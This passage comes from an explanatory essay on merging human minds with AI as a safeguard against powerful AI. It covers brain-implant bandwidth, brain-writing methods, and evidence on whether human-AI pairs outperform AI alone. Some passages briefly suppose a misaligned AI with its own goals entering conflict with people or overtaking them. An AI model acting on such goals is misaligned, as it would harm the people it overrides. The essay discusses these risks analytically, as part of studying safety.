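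According to this argument, the identity and parity routes might prevent a war, but the people they were meant to protect might no longer exist. The argument does not apply to dependence or the information route, which keep people and machines separate. Unlike most of the other objections, it still partly applies when the AI is well aligned. Even a machine half that tried to preserve its human partner's values might change them by doing nearly all of the thinking, unless it took care to limit its share.

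### Helping dangerous research along with safety research

The people who build more powerful AI would also use better tools for thinking. niplav sees no reason to expect safety researchers to get implants before everyone else, and argues that making both groups more intelligent would do no good on balance unless it also made them wiser.

Suppose making AI safe takes 20 more years of research and building a dangerous AI takes 10. The safety research would finish ten years too late. If tools let everyone work twice as fast, the safety research would take ten years and the dangerous AI five, so the research would still finish too late. Tools help only if they speed up safety research more than they speed up work on dangerous AI.

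Research on implants could even give AI an advantage over humans. Bain, McCay and Singh, in *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (2026), suggest that advanced neurotechnology will produce more data and better models of the brain, which AI researchers could use. Shulman has a similar concern about brain emulation, that someone might use a partial understanding of the brain to build a new kind of AI before anyone could emulate a particular person.

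In reply, niplav suggests that one company might gain a long lead and supply its devices only to safety researchers, although a company hoping to sell implants to the public would have good reasons not to. Wisdom may also not be separate from intelligence, and people may mostly ignore the danger because they have never worked through the arguments. If so, more intelligent people might be easier to persuade, but niplav notes that most researchers who advance AI are already very intelligent.

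This objection applies to parity by any means, including cyborgism and other augmentation without implants. It also applies to the information route when brain data helps developers make AI more capable. It does not apply to the identity or dependence routes once they are in place. If today's AI were well aligned, faster research would be much less worrying, but developers would still have to align each more powerful successor.

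### Whether implants could arrive in time

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." It compares the idea to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, it argues, but anyone able to build one could have built the car long before. By the time someone could run ten computers with her mind, an AI might be running a million, and ten thousand times faster.

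Some supporters of implants accept that there is little time. In *We have to Upgrade*, McCaleb (2023) expected AGI around 2026 or 2027 and thought people would lose control of AI two or three years later. But Neuralink's implant is still experimental and does not make healthy people more intelligent.

One commenter on McCaleb's post thought that even if researchers could already make chimpanzees much more intelligent, they would probably need 15 years to adapt the method and test it on people. Counting from 2023, that would be 2038, about nine years after McCaleb's date for losing control. Another commenter began a neuroscience doctorate to work on enhancing intelligence, but left after concluding that enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. This person now thinks delaying AI is easier than speeding up enhancement by the same amount.

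Implants are also slow to replace. Anders Sandberg, who studies human enhancement, said in an IEEE Spectrum Q&A that he can upgrade his phone at a shop, but upgrading an implant would mean going to hospital to have something removed from his brain. Shulman doubts that any implant could raise an adult's intelligence much, because many of the differences between people arise while the brain is developing.

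Supporters reply that the pace depends partly on funding. Interfaces could be profitable and help many patients, so investors might fund much faster progress, and governments could back a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AI may also speed up the research, but the AI most useful for designing implants is also the most likely to overtake people before the implants are ready.

Timing is a serious problem for achieving identity and parity through implants, but much less so for software, which people already use, and for scalp sensors. Salib and Goldstein's legal rights for AI would require new laws but no advances in neuroscience. If AI were well aligned, a delay in implants would hardly matter. Shulman expects advanced AI to develop brain emulation quickly and thinks emulation would probably be far more powerful than an implant. People could then take their time deciding whether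 they wanted it.

*If Anyone Builds It* still supports making people more intelligent so that they might find a way out of the danger, but not as a substitute for halting AI research.

### Whether anyone should need brain surgery to be safe

Russell's objection would remain even if the implants worked and arrived in time. He told Zagórna that Musk sees merging mainly as a defence against losing outright to superintelligent machines. If people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, Russell said, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". He also expects that if enhancement worked, everyone would have to have it, because those who refused would become second-class citizens. Musk hopes that billions of connected people would balance one another's power, but this works only if nearly everyone joins, so the pressure to do so would be hard to avoid.

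Buterin would answer that surgery is a lesser evil than an oppressive world government, even for someone who agrees that humanity should never have got into this position. A device that needed no implant in brain tissue, like the one Merge Labs hopes to build, would make the choice less drastic, but people would still be under pressure to accept the device.

Russell's point gives people a reason to try everything else before merging, including slowing AI down and designing systems that do not pursue a fixed objective, the approach he favours. If developers succeeded in building well-aligned AI, nobody would need surgery to survive it. The point does not show that merging would fail, and it counts against identity and parity only when they require surgery. It does not count against trade with separate AI systems or the use of data from volunteers.

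## How much information can pass between a brain and a machine

Musk's main argument for implants is that a faster connection would let people keep pace with AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he asked listeners to imagine communicating 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster than normal. But the implant might not be able to carry information that fast, or the person might not be able to produce it that fast.

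### How an implant turns brain activity into words

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech implant in unusual detail. A team led from the University of California, Davis, developed it for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He is paralysed and his speech is very hard to understand, but the speech area of his motor cortex is still active when he tries to speak.

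In 2023 surgeons placed four small arrays in that area, each with 64 electrodes. Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. When a neuron fires, it causes a very brief change in voltage, called a spike. Software filters out slower changes and counts a spike whenever the voltage falls below a threshold, which it sets at 4.5 times the electrode's typical signal level.

The software then reduces the recording to a smaller set of numbers, called features. For each electrode, it counts the spikes in the last 20 milliseconds and measures how strong the signal was at the frequencies typical of spikes. With 256 electrodes, this gives 512 features.

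The decoder is a neural network that takes in these numbers and estimates, every 80 milliseconds, how likely it is that the man is trying to make each of 39 English speech sounds, or none. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely ones. Suppose the decoder rates "p" and "b" as equally likely at the start of a word. If the words before it are "I walked the dog in the", the language model will choose "park" over "bark".

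Words appear on a screen while the man is still speaking. When he finishes, the system processes the whole sentence again, which typically takes just under two seconds with the newest decoder. It can then read the sentence aloud in a voice like the one he had before his illness. He can correct mistakes with his eyes or with a cursor he also controls through the implant.

The recorded signals change slowly, so a decoder that works well today may make more mistakes next month. The system therefore keeps retraining the decoder in the background on new sentences. It tests each new version on sentences held back from training, and adopts it only if it does better than the current one. The man needs to practise on at most twenty sentences at the start of a day, and often on none.

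The amount of data shrinks at each step. Each second, the electrodes take about 7.7 million measurements, the software turns them into 25,600 numbers, and the man gets about one word. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) compares this to a funnel. More electrodes can help the decoder find the right word, but they do not give the man more words to say. Musk's argument therefore depends on how much information comes out of an implant, while the number of electrodes only indicates how much data goes in.

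### How to measure the speed of a connection

Engineers measure information in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as the result of a coin toss. To test how well someone can control a cursor, researchers often show them a grid of squares and ask them to select whichever one lights up. The bit rate is

$$B=\log_2(N-1)\times\frac{\max(S_c-S_i,\,0)}{t},$$

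where $N$ is the number of squares, $S_c$ and $S_i$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and $t$ is the time in seconds.

The formula treats the grid like an on-screen keyboard. One key is reserved for deleting mistakes, which leaves $N-1$ keys for writing. Each wrong selection cancels out a correct one, because the person would have to make another selection to delete it.

A 35-by-35 grid has 1,225 squares, so one correct selection carries $\log_2 1224$, or about 10.3 bits. If someone makes 70 correct selections and 4 incorrect ones in a minute, the net number is 66, or 1.1 per second, which gives a bit rate of about 11.3 bits per second.

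### What the best systems can do

Neuralink announced a result of almost exactly this size in October 2026. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports that participant P15 reached 11.32 bits per second. Two other participants beat the company's previous record of 10.39. Neuralink thinks P15's score is higher than most people without a disability would get.

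Along with the record, the company announced a new way to train decoders, which may matter more to its users, who had been spending about ten minutes a day on recalibration. Most of the brain recordings Neuralink had collected were unlabelled, meaning nobody had noted what the person was trying to do at each moment. The company used more than 50,000 hours of recordings to train models that detect recurring patterns without labels. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, a 2025 study with the same general aim, had 2,000 hours of recordings. Neuralink's models turn a noisy, changing signal into a more stable one for the decoder to use. Some participants now need ten minutes of recalibration a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

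Neuralink hopes to combine recordings from many people into a general model of the motor cortex, so that a new user could start almost immediately. Łysoń reports that models trained on several people's data have not yet improved live performance, so for now each user still has to supply most of their own training data.

The company's speech study, called VOICE, is at an earlier stage. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that one participant with ALS produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. About one word in 17 was wrong. Neuralink plans to enrol around six people, mainly to find out whether the device and the surgery are safe. As 虎嗅网 points out, the company has not said whether 75 words a minute was a peak or an average, or whether the participant knew in advance what to say.

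*Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control* (John-Anyaehie, 2026) reports that Neuralink's new pivotal trial is open for enrolment and will test whether the implant helps people with severe paralysis use computers. Even a good result would not show that healthy people could communicate faster with an implant.

Over 19 months, the man in the UC Davis study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. He rated 53 percent of his sentences as completely correct straight away and corrected another 13 percent himself. A further 26 percent were mostly correct. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got more than 99 percent of words right.

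With a head-controlled mouse, he could write only 6.3 words a minute, about a ninth of his speed with the implant. But people talk at about 160 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, so someone who can speak would communicate faster by talking to a phone than by using the implant. The man's system also runs on a wheeled rack of computers and connects to his brain through wires that pass through the skin.

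Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes Brain2Qwerty v2, a system that learned to reconstruct typed sentences from brain recordings made without surgery. Nine volunteers each typed for ten hours while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brains, a technique called magnetoencephalography (MEG). The system got 61 percent of the words right, or 78 percent for the best participant. Other non-invasive methods had reached 8 percent. Accuracy kept improving as the researchers added data, so better results may follow.

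Brain2Qwerty could eventually help people who cannot type, but the volunteers who tested it could, and it missed about four in ten words while their keyboards captured all of them. It also relies on MEG scanners, which are large and need shielding from outside magnetic fields, so people cannot yet wear them in daily life.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The highest figure comes from Paradromics, an American implant company. Its paper *Think Fast* reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 with a delay of 11. The company played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded activity in their auditory cortex, and used a decoder to identify the tones from the recordings. The bit rate is the mutual information between the tones played and the tones decoded.

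This is a good test of the hardware because it shows that the implant can pick up a lot of information quickly. But the sheep did not choose the tones and were not trying to communicate. The information came from a loudspeaker, which can produce new tones as fast as the engineers like, whereas a person has to decide what to say.

Paradromics has since begun testing the device in people. In September 2026 the company announced that its first participant, a woman with a motor neuron disease, had used it to speak in real time and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Her first freely chosen sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say." The announcement does not give a bit rate for her.

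The same person can be faster with a brain implant in one cursor test and with an eye tracker in another, depending on the size of the squares. Card and colleagues tested their participant on a grid of 14 by 14 small squares, where he reached 2.90 bits per second with the implant and 0.80 with an eye tracker. On a grid of 6 by 6 larger squares, he reached 1.67 with the implant and 2.59 with the eye tracker.

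P15's record also should not be compared directly with an ordinary mouse's score on a different test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports between about 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second for the mouse. That test scores each movement by the target's distance and size, rather than by how many squares the person could have chosen. Although both scores are in bits per second, P15 was not using a cursor twice as fast as a mouse. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, also warns that laboratories use different tasks and calculate results differently.

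Speech is harder still to convert into bits. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites two estimates for ordinary speech. Counting the sounds gives about 39 bits per second, while counting the words gives about 13. At 160 words a minute, that is roughly 15 bits per word by the first method and 5 by the second. The UC Davis participant's 56 words a minute would then be 14 or 4.5 bits per second, before allowing for mistakes.

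Words per minute can mislead too. In 2023 one team reported 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and another reported 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000, which is a much harder task. The slower system got almost a quarter of the words wrong, according to 虎嗅网, whereas Neuralink's participant had an error rate of 5.8 percent. The technology has clearly improved a great deal since 2023, but it is much less clear which of today's implants is best. That matters less for Musk's argument than how any of them compares with a person's own voice and hands.

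### Whether people think at ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human behaviour is extremely slow. They estimate that people handle about 10 bits per second in activities as different as typing, speaking, memorising numbers and solving a Rubik's cube, whereas the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

The information rate for a task depends on how many different outcomes a person could have produced and how quickly the person settled on one. A very fast typist, for example, might press ten keys a second. English is predictable, since "q" is nearly always followed by "u", so a letter of ordinary text carries only about one bit on average, compared with almost five if every key were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. How hard she presses the keys does not count, because it does not change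 the text.

A similar calculation works for the Rubik's cube. The Transmitter reports that Tommy Cherry solved one blindfolded in 12.78 seconds in 2023. That time includes studying the cube before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about $4.3\times10^{19}$ possible arrangements, so memorising one takes about 65 bits. If Cherry spent half the time studying, he took in about 10 bits per second.

The estimate for the senses starts with the eye. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts* summarises it: one eye has six million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each can convey about 270 bits per second, which gives a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Measuring further along would give a much lower figure, since *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the retina's output to the brain at only about ten million bits per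 second. But this difference affects the larger of Zheng and Meister's two numbers, and the case for implants depends on the smaller one.

Some researchers think the smaller number is too low, or applies to only some of what people do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an objection by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but argue that it does not hold for the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Someone walking across a rocky beach constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking about them. Paradromics estimates that coordinating the joints takes 465 bits per second.

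This is a reasonable objection to a claim about the whole brain, and it matters for medicine because a robotic arm that received hundreds of bits per second could move much more gracefully than one that received ten. The objection helps Musk's argument less, because someone planning a company's budget with an AI needs to tell it what she wants, and precise data about the position of her arm wouldn't help her do that.

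Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, question whether the rate at which people process information has a fixed limit. They studied tasks in which people follow a moving target, and separated the predictable part of the movement from the surprises that people had to correct for. People processed more information when the task was harder. The low rates in other tasks may therefore partly reflect how much effort people thought was worthwhile. That leaves some room for improvement, but it is far from showing that the rate could rise a thousandfold.

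The speech estimate of 39 bits per second is also well above ten. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Paradromics founder Matt Angle interprets the evidence as showing a bottleneck of less than 50 bits per second. Whether the limit is 10 or 50 bits per second, a person produces information far more slowly than a computer can receive it.

Jiang explains that the rate might be so low, even though people's behaviour is so complicated, because only decisions count towards it. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube has to position her fingers, grip the cube and correct the movement by touch, but all this serves one decision. Trained movements and the body take care of the rest. Conversation works in a similar way. A friend's message, "Usual place at eight?", contains very little information, but it brings to mind a restaurant, a route and several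 years of dinners.

People who share more background can communicate more without sending more bits. A message that relies on this background would mean nothing to a stranger. An AI assistant that had worked with someone for a year might understand "do it like last time", which would save that person several minutes of explanation. Ordinary software can provide this sort of improvement without brain surgery.

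### Whether the limit is in the connection or the brain

A person connected to a machine cannot send deliberate messages faster than the connection carries them, or faster than she can form them. In symbols,

$$R \le \min(C_{\text{link}},\,C_{\text{person}}),$$

where $R$ is the rate at which she can communicate, $C_{\text{link}}$ is the capacity of the connection and $C_{\text{person}}$ is the rate at which she can decide what to communicate. If she can produce 40 bits per second, replacing a link that carries 200 with one that carries a trillion makes no difference.

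For a paralysed person, the connection clearly limits how fast information can pass. The UC Davis participant had plenty to say but couldn't say it quickly, and even with his implant he speaks at only about a third of the normal rate, so better speech implants could help him considerably more. In cursor control, the person seems closer to being the limit, since Neuralink's best users already score as well as people who use their hands.

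Healthy people also lose some time when communicating with machines. Musk rightly complains that typing with thumbs is slow. *Toward the Clinical Translation* gives an average smartphone typing speed of 36 words a minute. People can already talk to AI systems, however, and talking is more than four times as fast. According to Scientific American, Meister thinks Musk could communicate with a computer no faster through a brain connection than by telephone.

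Meister may be too confident. All the estimates of human speed come from people using their bodies, and Jiang accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or ideas that the mouth and hands are too slow to express. Nobody has measured such a stream. Researchers could look for it by testing whether people with implants begin to outperform the best able-bodied people at many different tasks. P15's record is slight evidence that they might, but it comes from a task in which a computer chose the targets and the person only had to select them.

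There are also reasons to doubt that a much faster stream exists. Jiang points out that the brain evolved to control a body, and that its rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor of thousands. A brain would have had no use for producing intentions a thousand times faster than any body could act on them.

If the limit is in the connection, implants would help people keep pace for a while. If they made a healthy person's communication four times faster than speech, two doublings of AI capability would cancel the gain, by the simple model of a constant advantage described earlier. If the limit is in the brain, implants would not provide even this temporary gain, and the parity route would need some way to speed up thinking itself. A limit in the brain would also weaken the case for Musk's version of the identity route. He hopes that a fast enough AI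 layer would no longer feel separate, but the AI would spend nearly all its time waiting for the person's next thought.

The information route depends much less on the answer, because an implant could record surprise, fatigue or the sense of having made a mistake without the person having to express them. An AI might learn a lot this way about what someone values, even if she could state her values at only 10 bits per second.

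But a decoder may read signals that the person does not want to express. Someone may think of an insult and decide not to use it. Jiang argues that a decoded state counts as communication only once the person has selected and confirmed it, and confirming takes time. A system could send far more than 10 bits per second about a person, but she could not approve all of it. Designers would have to choose between a slow connection that sends what she has approved and a fast one that also sends a good deal she has not.

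### What it would take to write a thought

Merging minds with machines also requires sending information into the brain, and the technology for that is much further behind the technology for reading information out. A decoder can learn from examples without anyone understanding exactly what the neurons are doing, but to write a thought, engineers would have to know which neural activity to produce and have a way to produce it.

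The most established method is electrical stimulation. An electrode passes a small current into the tissue, and the neurons around it fire. Doctors use this to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. Some devices monitor brain activity and adjust the stimulation in response. These treatments change how a brain circuit behaves, much as a pacemaker changes the heart's rhythm, but they do not convey information to the patient.

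Stimulating areas that handle touch comes closer to sending a message. Jiang cites an experiment in which such stimulation let a person using a robotic arm feel touch and control the arm better. The person could feel that the hand had made contact, which is useful and easy to understand, but this is only a sensation, and the person still has to work out what to do about it.

Visual prostheses use the same principle. When an electrode stimulates the visual cortex, the person usually sees a small spot of light. With enough electrodes and a camera, a device could arrange the spots into rough outlines of objects. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a human study of the company's visual implant as upcoming and reports that the company has implanted one in a blind cat.

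This method could carry a lot of data. An implant that controlled 1,000 separate spots, switching each on or off ten times a second, would send up to 10,000 bits per second. It could even spell out sentences, but the person would still have to read them and would understand them no faster than sentences on a phone. A computer screen already shows people far more than they can take in, so a wider channel into the visual cortex would help a blind person but do little to help a sighted person keep up with an AI.

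Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound and molecules instead of electrodes. One approach uses gene therapy to give chosen neurons a gene for a protein that responds to ultrasound. A device then aims sound waves at those neurons to make them fire. Because the gene's activity can be restricted to one type of cell, engineers could select neurons by type as well as location, which an electrode cannot do. The device could also reach a large area without anything sticking into the brain.

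However, sound is hard to focus on a small point. It travels through brain tissue at about 1,500 metres per second, so ultrasound at one million cycles per second has a wavelength of about 1.5 millimetres. A focal spot of about that size contains tens of thousands of neurons. Higher frequencies would give a smaller spot, but less of the sound would get through the skull. Most experiments with this technique have been on animals. At its present precision, it is better suited to changing a person's mood or alertness than to conveying a particular idea.

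Another approach is to graft new neurons into the brain. Engineers grow the cells on a device, place it on the brain's surface and let the cells' fibres grow into the tissue, where they can form connections with the neurons already there. The device then activates the grafted cells, for example with light, and they pass the signal on. Living cells could eventually make far more connections than metal electrodes, and with less damage. But engineers do not decide where each fibre goes, so the brain would have to learn what the new signals meant, as a child learns to make sense of what it sees. The research is at an early stage, and it offers a promising way to connect devices to the brain more than a way to send thoughts.

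None of these methods solves the problem Bostrom raised, which is that each brain represents ideas in its own way. To tell someone that a bridge was unsafe, an AI would need to know how that person's brain represents bridges and danger, and how it would connect the two. The memory chip tested in rats, described earlier, is far from being able to do this. It strengthened one of two patterns, so it conveyed at most one bit at a time, and it could do that only because researchers had already recorded the patterns.

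Skills would be harder to write into a brain than Musk's comparison of brains and computers suggests. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The pattern would fit the pianist's fingers, muscles and hearing, which differ from the recipient's. The recipient would still have to practise, although stimulation might help her learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written directly. Until someone finds out how, an AI will have to explain things to people in words and pictures, which take time to understand.

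## Whether a human still adds anything to a strong AI

A fast connection to a person is useful to a strong AI only if the person has something to contribute. If the AI does better alone, a company that wants good results has a reason to leave the person out, and an AI with its own goals has less reason to avoid conflict with people. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary for much the same reason.

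The test of whether a human still adds anything is complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. AI can help someone a great deal without the pair meeting that test. For example, a weak chess player will play far better with a strong program, but the program might play better still without the player.

### When a pair beats the machine alone

Suppose an AI gives an answer, and a person either accepts it or replaces it with her own. She can change the result only in the cases where she overrules the AI. If those cases make up a share $o$ of the total, and she is right in a share $h$ of them while the AI is right in a share $a$, then

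$$A_{\text{pair}} = A_{\text{AI}} + o\,(h-a),$$

where $A$ is accuracy over all cases. The pair therefore beats the AI only if the person is right more often than the AI on the cases where she overrules it. How good she is on the other cases makes no difference.

Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time and an AI does so 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases she gets wrong, and both are wrong in only $0.3\times0.1$, or 3 percent, of cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would therefore be right 97 percent of the time. But if the doctor uses her own answer in a random fifth of cases and the AI's in the rest, the pair's accuracy is $0.8\times90+0.2\times70$, or 86 percent, which is worse than the AI alone.

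Real doctors fall between these extremes. In 100 cases, the doctor and the AI would disagree about 34 times, and the AI would be right in 27 of those. The doctor has to identify the other seven. If she overrules the AI ten times and is right in six of them, the pair's accuracy reaches 92 percent. If she is right in only four, it falls to 88 percent.

As AI improves, it becomes harder for a human to get better results by overruling it. An AI that is right 99 percent of the time makes one mistake in 100 cases. If a doctor overruled it in three of those cases, including the one it got wrong, the doctor would gain at most one right answer and lose two.

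Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, studied yes-or-no decisions in which the pair keeps any answer that both gave. They proved that the pair beats the AI alone only if the person is right more than half the time when the final decision follows her over the AI. For the pair to beat the person as well, the AI must also be right more than half the time when the decision follows it over her. If the AI is more accurate than the person, meeting the first condition guarantees the second.

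They then looked at seven medical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and made a final decision. The last column here is calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Pair | Clinician right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
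| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Clinicians working with the AI did better than either did alone in three of the seven studies, the same three in which clinicians alone did better than the AI alone. In the spinal study, doctors sometimes changed an answer on which they and the AI had agreed. These changes made sixteen right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, but the doctors' other corrections more than made up for the loss.

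Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest a different problem, because clinicians often overruled the AI, usually when it was right. In all four studies, they kept their first diagnosis in about two thirds or more of the disagreements, including 440 of 507 with the knee scans. None of the seven studies was a controlled experiment, and in five the researchers simulated the AI. The two that used a real AI system were both successes, but two studies are too few to conclude much from.

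Even good judgement about whom to believe helps only if the person and the AI make different mistakes. If the doctor was also wrong in every case where the AI was wrong, a perfect judge could do no better than the AI. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) proves a version of this for teams that combine their answers according to how confident each member is. Such a team can beat its best member only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a threshold. The threshold falls as the number of possible answers rises, and with sixteen answers it is about a quarter as high as with two. The proof does not cover discussions in which a person and an AI reach an answer that neither had at first.

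*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models what happens as an AI gets stronger. A weak AI can make people perform worse, because its advice isn't good enough to make up for their misuse of it. When the AI is very strong, people's misuse of its advice makes it better to bypass them. A person and an AI can complement each other only between these two levels of strength, and this range shrinks as the overlap between them grows. In some cases the range disappears, because the AI becomes good enough to replace people before it becomes good enough to help them.

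### What happened to human-computer teams in chess

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he played a match of "advanced chess" against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match did not show whether either player improved on his computer, because no computer played alone.

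A 2005 tournament on the website Playchess gave a better comparison. Its "freestyle" format let anyone enter with any help they liked. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra went out before the quarter-finals. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and four chess programs. In the final they beat a team that included a grandmaster. Kasparov credited their win to their skill in getting the computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a good way of working with the machines could matter more than a strong player or a strong computer.

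Two years later, people seemed to add much less. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reported that a program playing by itself on 32 processors had finished first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of another freestyle event. Programs playing alone made up about half the entrants and five of the ten qualifiers, so a human partner no longer improved a team's chances of qualifying.

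Correspondence chess gives people more opportunity to contribute, because they have days to consider a move and may use any program. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to beat opponents who had similar programs. In one game, the programs of the time recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead in a drawn endgame. Edwards instead chose a rook move that led to a different endgame that he could win, although the programs could not calculate that far ahead.

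Programs based on neural networks have since removed most of these chances. In his championship, Edwards won only two more games than he lost, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game he spent 37 moves manoeuvring his opponent into advancing one pawn. He believed he could force the pawn further, but this would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules.

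The next world final ended in August 2025. It had 126 draws, and the only ten wins came because a player died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten people shared the title. In the following final, 54 percent of the games had finished by August 2026, and all of them were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

The players may still contribute something, even though so many games are drawn. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so a person who saved a program from an occasional mistake would still only draw. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) insists that the top players still invest an enormous amount of time, and he challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running the program Stockfish could match them to prove it. A fair test would be to enter an unaided program in a world final. The results of these finals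 do show that no player could add enough to beat another who had similar programs.

### The experiments of 2020 to 2023

The largest review of human-AI pairs covers a period before most of today's AI systems existed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons in total. MIT Sloan (2024) described the review as the first large-scale analysis of its kind.

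On average, the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of their two members. If scores typically varied by about 10 points, that would be a difference of 2.3 points. The pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but on these measures it would usually have been better to use only the stronger member of the pair.

Pairs did 0.27 standard deviations worse than their better member when participants chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when participants created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creating, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide. Someone can have the idea for a picture and let the AI fill in the details, whereas in most of the decision tasks the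 person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked one. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. These did slightly better on average, but there were too few to be sure.

The result depended even more on whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. When people were better than the AI, pairs beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One experiment found both results with the same design. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people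 the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so those tasks now belong to the group where pairs did worse. But the review left out tasks that a person or an AI could do only with the other's help, and a partnership would be most useful for those.

### Newer experiments in medicine and business

Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of doctors. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76 percent on written cases and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

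A trial in kidney medicine found a larger benefit. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, a set of difficult cases and let them list up to three diagnoses for each. Participants included the right diagnosis 37.2 percent of the time without AI and 57.5 percent with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 percent.

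The trial also recorded participants' answers before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, which shows how the pair lost those 20 points. In 178 cases, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Participants corrected themselves in 85 of these and kept a wrong answer in the other 93. A wrong suggestion from GPT-5 turned only one of 69 initially right answers into a wrong one. These doctors would have done better by trusting the AI more, but that would be dangerous with a less accurate system. Bentegeac and colleagues also describe another 2026 trial, in which doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary resources and 85 and 82 percent with two different ways of working with an AI. The AI alone scored 90 percent.

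Members of the public had more trouble. In the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

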